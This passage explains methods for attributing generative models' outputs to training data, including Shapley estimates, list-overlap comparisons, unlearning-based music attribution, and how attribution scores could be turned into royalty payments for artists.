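An artist with many works can have a large total influence even if each work matters very little.

| Painter | Works in the training set | Total influence | Influence per work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 2,000 | 0.100 | 0.00005 |
| Brandt | 10 | 0.020 | 0.002 |

Adler's total is five times Brandt's, but Brandt's average per work is 40 times Adler's. A developer who wants to know what would happen if one painter withdrew needs the totals. The average is a better measure of how much the model got from each picture, but it doesn't predict how much another painting by Brandt would add, because the eleventh may add much less than the first.

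These totals come from removing all of a painter's works at once. Adding up the effects of removing each work separately can give a very different number. In the earlier example of two painters with the same style, the separate effects were both zero and the joint effect was 0.6. The sum can also be too large. Suppose a model learns a style only if it sees both an artist's woodcuts and their paintings, and the style's presence is 0.8 with both and 0.2 otherwise. Removing either set lowers the presence by 0.6, so the separate effects add up to 1.2, but removing both lowers it by only 0.6.

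The direction of this error matters when several artists leave. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What's a Credit Worth?*, a study of payment for AI music, that when several musicians with distinctive styles withdraw, the loss exceeds the sum of their individual losses. That is true of interchangeable artists, because each can replace the other until both are gone, but it is less clear for distinctive ones. If their value comes from combinations of their styles, as the paper suggests, adding up the individual losses counts the same combination more than once, as with the woodcuts and paintings.

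### The Shapley study of contributors

Lin and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether adding up the scores of each contributor's individual images could replace measuring those images directly as a group. The first used 20 classes of small photographs, treated each class as one contributor, and measured how varied and recognisable the generated images were. The second used 50 celebrities and measured the diversity of the generated faces. The third, the experiment with 258 Post-Impressionist artists, used the 90th-percentile aesthetic score of 50 generated pictures to imitate a user who keeps only the best ones.

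Fine-tuning a smaller model for each sampled group of artists took 10.5 minutes, including generating the pictures, and was 18.6 times faster than retraining.

The table gives linear datamodeling scores in per cent.

| Method | Photograph classes | Celebrities | Artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK scores, summed | 7.9 | 3.2 | −8.2 |
| D-TRAK scores, summed | 10.9 | −27.2 | 11.3 |
| Average aesthetic score of the artist's works | | | 24.9 |
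| Leave-one-out | 30.7 | −1.2 | 3.7 |
| Shapley estimate | 61.5 | 26.3 | 61.4 |

For the artists, the average aesthetic score of their own works predicted the results better than any sum of gradient scores, even though it involves no attribution. The gradient methods were at a disadvantage because they estimate influence on particular images, so the researchers had to average those estimates to get a score for the whole model.

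The artist experiment also shows that readers can learn little about the size of an influence from a good ranking. The drop of only 1.86% in the aesthetic score mentioned earlier came from removing about 103 artists. Removing the artists with the highest average aesthetic scores lowered the score by 1.27%, and removing D-TRAK's top artists raised it by 0.58%. In the photograph experiment, by contrast, removing the top 40% of contributors by Shapley value lowered the measured quality by 23.23%.

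The top artists' pictures tended to have vivid colours, which makes sense for a ranking by aesthetic score. As in other tests on a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, the credits leave out whatever the model had learned before fine-tuning.

### How far the lists overlap

A list of influential works is more informative if it changes with the generated picture. Serrà and colleagues checked whether the lists differ by comparing the top 2% of training images for different generated pictures. Two random lists of that length would share 2% of their entries on average.

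| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| CLIP similarity | 5.9% | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| D-TRAK | 3.6% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| Diffusion Attribution Score | 3.9% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| MUCS | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| AbU | 32.0% | 39.6% | 25.9% |

On ArtBench-10, each list has 1,000 images. Two of MUCS's lists shared about 30 of them, compared with 20 expected by chance, while two of AbU's shared almost 400. For most methods, therefore, the lists for different pictures contain largely different images. The researchers say the extra overlap may come from "hubs", items that rank high for many outputs, but they consider it too small to undermine their tests. Some overlap is reasonable, because two generated landscapes may well depend on some of the same paintings.

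Different methods often disagree about which training images most influenced the same picture. On ArtBench-10, the lists from D-TRAK and the Diffusion Attribution Score shared 60.7% of their images, as expected from two closely related gradient methods. MUCS shared 36.0% with D-TRAK, 19.9% with CLIP similarity and 6.3% with AbU. Two different lists can both be useful if the training set contains many interchangeable works. But an artist who appears on one list and not on another has reason to ask which method the developer chose.

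Serrà and colleagues combined methods by taking a weighted sum of seven rankings, with the most weight on MUCS. This raised the average AUC on ArtBench-10 slightly, from 0.843 to 0.859. It also improved results on MS COCO but worsened them on CIFAR-10.

A combination of MUCS with three similarity measures that needs less computation did equally well on MS COCO (0.801), but scored only 0.713 on CIFAR-10, where MUCS alone scored 0.897. On MS COCO, the three similarity measures without MUCS scored 0.755, almost the same as MUCS alone (0.757). The researchers set the weights according to how well each method had done in the same tests, so the gains may be smaller on new data. Combining lists is worth trying where the individual methods are weak, but adding a poor method to a good one can make the results worse.

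### Influential for one output or for all of them

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, separate works that matter for one output from works that rank high for nearly everything. They first put the scores for each output on a common scale, then split the score of training item $i$ for output $t$ into three parts:

$$s_{i,t} = g_i + h_{i,c} + r_{i,t}$$

The global part, $g_i$, is the item's average score over all outputs. The researchers subtract it from the item's scores, then group outputs with similar patterns of remaining scores. The group part, $h_{i,c}$, is the item's average remaining score within the output's group $c$. The specific part, $r_{i,t}$, is what is left after subtracting both the global and group parts.

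Leaving the groups aside, suppose two music tracks have these scores for three outputs:

| Training track | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Y | 2.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 |

Track X ranks above Y for output 1, but X scores about the same for every output. After subtracting each track's average score, X has 0 for output 1 and Y has 2.5, so Y's influence is much more specific to that output.

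Han and colleagues fine-tuned four music models on 30,000 ten-second segments and generated 480 outputs from each. The global part made up 1.4% to 65.1% of the variation in scores, depending on the model and attribution method, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. The group part made up 2.8% to 23.9%, compared with about 2% by chance. The groups matched genres poorly. Two outputs in the same group had the same genre at most 20% of the time, compared with 8% for random groups. Listeners may therefore have no name for a style that shows up as a pattern of influence.

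A high score for every output could be an error in the method, so the researchers removed the top 3,000 segments for each part of the score, global and specific, and fine-tuned the models again. In all four models, removing the segments with the highest global scores hurt predictions of the model's old outputs more than removing random segments did. Removing the segments with the highest specific scores hurt predictions for the targeted prompt more than for other prompts in its group. The effects were small. In one test on the smaller MusicGen model, removing the top global segments, a tenth of the training data, made each token of the old outputs about 0.3% less probable than removing random segments did.

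Putting all the outputs on a common scale also hides differences in magnitude. An output that no track influenced much gets scores as large as one that depended heavily on a few tracks. The split is useful for finding hubs, but anyone who wants to pay for influence also needs the original scores and a removal test.

### Tracing music on a larger scale

Work linking attribution to royalties is most advanced in music. In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, Choi, Koo and colleagues trained a text-to-music diffusion model on 115,000 tracks, about 4,356 hours of music, and adapted AbU to rank them.

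The researchers tuned the method on 40 varied training tracks. After the model unlearned one of these, that track should have ranked first, because unlearning should affect it most. With the best settings, it did. But when the researchers left in the silence that pads short tracks to two minutes, the unlearned track had an average rank of about 6,616, because the model was partly unlearning silence. Another setting put the right track first but turned some very short tracks into hubs, which appeared in the rankings for many different targets. These tracks ranked high because of how the method averaged the error over mostly silent recordings, not because of their musical importance.

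The researchers then generated 16 two-minute tracks and ranked the training tracks by their influence on each. Influence was concentrated in the top few tracks. It was related to similarity, but the two were far from interchangeable. Their correlation was 0.56 when the researchers compared tracks by the generator's internal activity, and 0.46 when they used CLAP, a network that produces embeddings for sound and text.

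Finding a track that the model has just unlearned is the easiest case, equivalent to tracing an exact copy. Choi and colleagues didn't retrain the model without the top-ranked tracks for a new output, so their study shows that the method can run on a large collection but not that it finds the sources of new music. Each ranking also took about 40 hours of graphics processor time, split across eight processors.

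### When scores become money

A ranking isn't enough to divide a payment, because someone has to turn the scores into shares. Choi and colleagues plotted their scores in two ways, min-max scaling and softmax, and these would make very different payment rules. Min-max scaling sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. Softmax replaces each score $s$ with $e^s$ and divides by the total. Suppose Adler, Brandt and Costa have scores of 3, 2 and 1:

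| Painter | Share in proportion to the score | Share after min-max scaling | Share after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Brandt | 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Costa | 17% | 0% | 9% |

The order is the same in every column, but Costa's share ranges from a sixth of the money to nothing. If another method gave the same scores multiplied by ten, the first two columns wouldn't change, but Adler's share under softmax would be more than 99.9%.

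*What's a Credit Worth?* found far larger differences in scale between real methods. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an audio model on the catalogues of 22 artists, then trained 22 more models that each left out one catalogue. They measured how much leaving out each catalogue raised the error on 200 generated pieces, and compared the results with the scores from two attribution methods. The two methods ranked artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000. For several artists, one method gave a positive score and the other a negative one.

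The researchers also calculated when royalties would be better than a fixed fee. They define the informativeness of an artist's scores as

$$I = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m, v)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)}$$

where $m$ is the artist's measured contribution and $v$ is the true one. If the errors are random, $I$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect measurement. The proposed royalty rate is $I/\alpha$, capped at 1, where $\alpha$ measures how much the artist dislikes an unpredictable income. For a typical artist in the study, $I$ was about 0.05. With an $\alpha$ of 2, the rate would be roughly 2.5% of the revenue attributed to that artist, and nearly all of the payment would be a fixed fee.

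At most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for royalties to be the better choice. A second experiment, with 100 artists and a model that generates notes instead of audio, found no such artists. The true contributions were also uncertain, because the audio experiment apparently trained only one model for each catalogue left out. Some of the mismatch between the scores and the true contributions may therefore come from random differences between training runs.

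The case for royalties also depends on what the payment is for. In the paper's model, a platform that cares only about profit would always choose a fixed fee, even with perfect attribution, because royalties fluctuate and it would have to compensate artists for that risk. The platform pays royalties only when the researchers add the goal that payments should follow contributions. That goal may be fair, but experiments can't show that it is right.

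Royalties can also give people a reason to manipulate the scores. Zhang and colleagues show that artists who report their own scores would gain by making the scores look steadier than they are, and conclude that someone else should calculate them. Collecting societies are already making arrangements for AI music. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) cites announcements of an AI licence from Sweden's STIM and of a collaboration between Canada's SOCAN and the company Musical AI on attribution and payment.

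### What a payment rule has to decide

Even perfect measurements would leave several choices open, including whether to pay for influence on outputs or simply for use in training. Han and colleagues describe legal proposals for both. Some scholars favour a general payment or a lump sum that depends on the provider's revenue, while authors' societies in the EU have proposed paying authors whose works influenced an output. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) points out that if developers disclosed which works they used, compensation for that use could be considered separately. It also describes systems that record which music goes into a particular generation, though these records do not show what the model had already learned in training.

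A rule that pays for influence has to account for redundancy. Adler and the forty other painters of swirling skies might each have no influence alone, even though the model's skies depend on them as a group. Leave-one-out scores would earn them nothing, while Shapley values would divide the credit among them. The rule also has to specify whether works that help with every output earn a little from each or a fixed fee, and how to treat negative scores. If Adler, Brandt and Costa had scores of 5, 3 and −2, Costa would owe a third of the total under a strictly proportional rule. Setting negative scores to zero avoids this but cuts Adler's share from 83% to 62.5% and Brandt's from 50% to 37.5%.

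The philosophers Khosrowi, Finn and Clark (2023) argue in *Diffusing the Creator* that a group creates an AI picture and that its members deserve different degrees of credit. Two of their criteria, relevance and non-redundancy, depend on what the picture would have looked like without a contribution, which removal experiments investigate. Another is control over how the output turns out. A user who refines a prompt many times has a good deal of control, while a painter whose works are in the training set has little or none over a particular picture. Khosrowi and colleagues say that value judgements remain even when the facts are known, and that their view doesn't settle who should be paid. A painter with a weak claim to have created a picture could still have a strong claim to payment for the use of their work.

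### What a published ranking should state

Anyone who publishes a ranking of influential artists or works should state:

- whether it measures resemblance, the effect of removal or unrequested reappearance, and for which outputs or prompts;
- what counts as one unit, how many works each unit contains, and which training data the ranking leaves out;
- the size of each score, and how high the top score would be if nothing had any influence;
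- how much the scores and the order vary across seeds, retrained models and attribution methods, with ties where the order is unstable;
- which items rank high for nearly every output;
- what happened when someone removed the top-ranked items together and retrained the model, compared with removing a random group of the same size.
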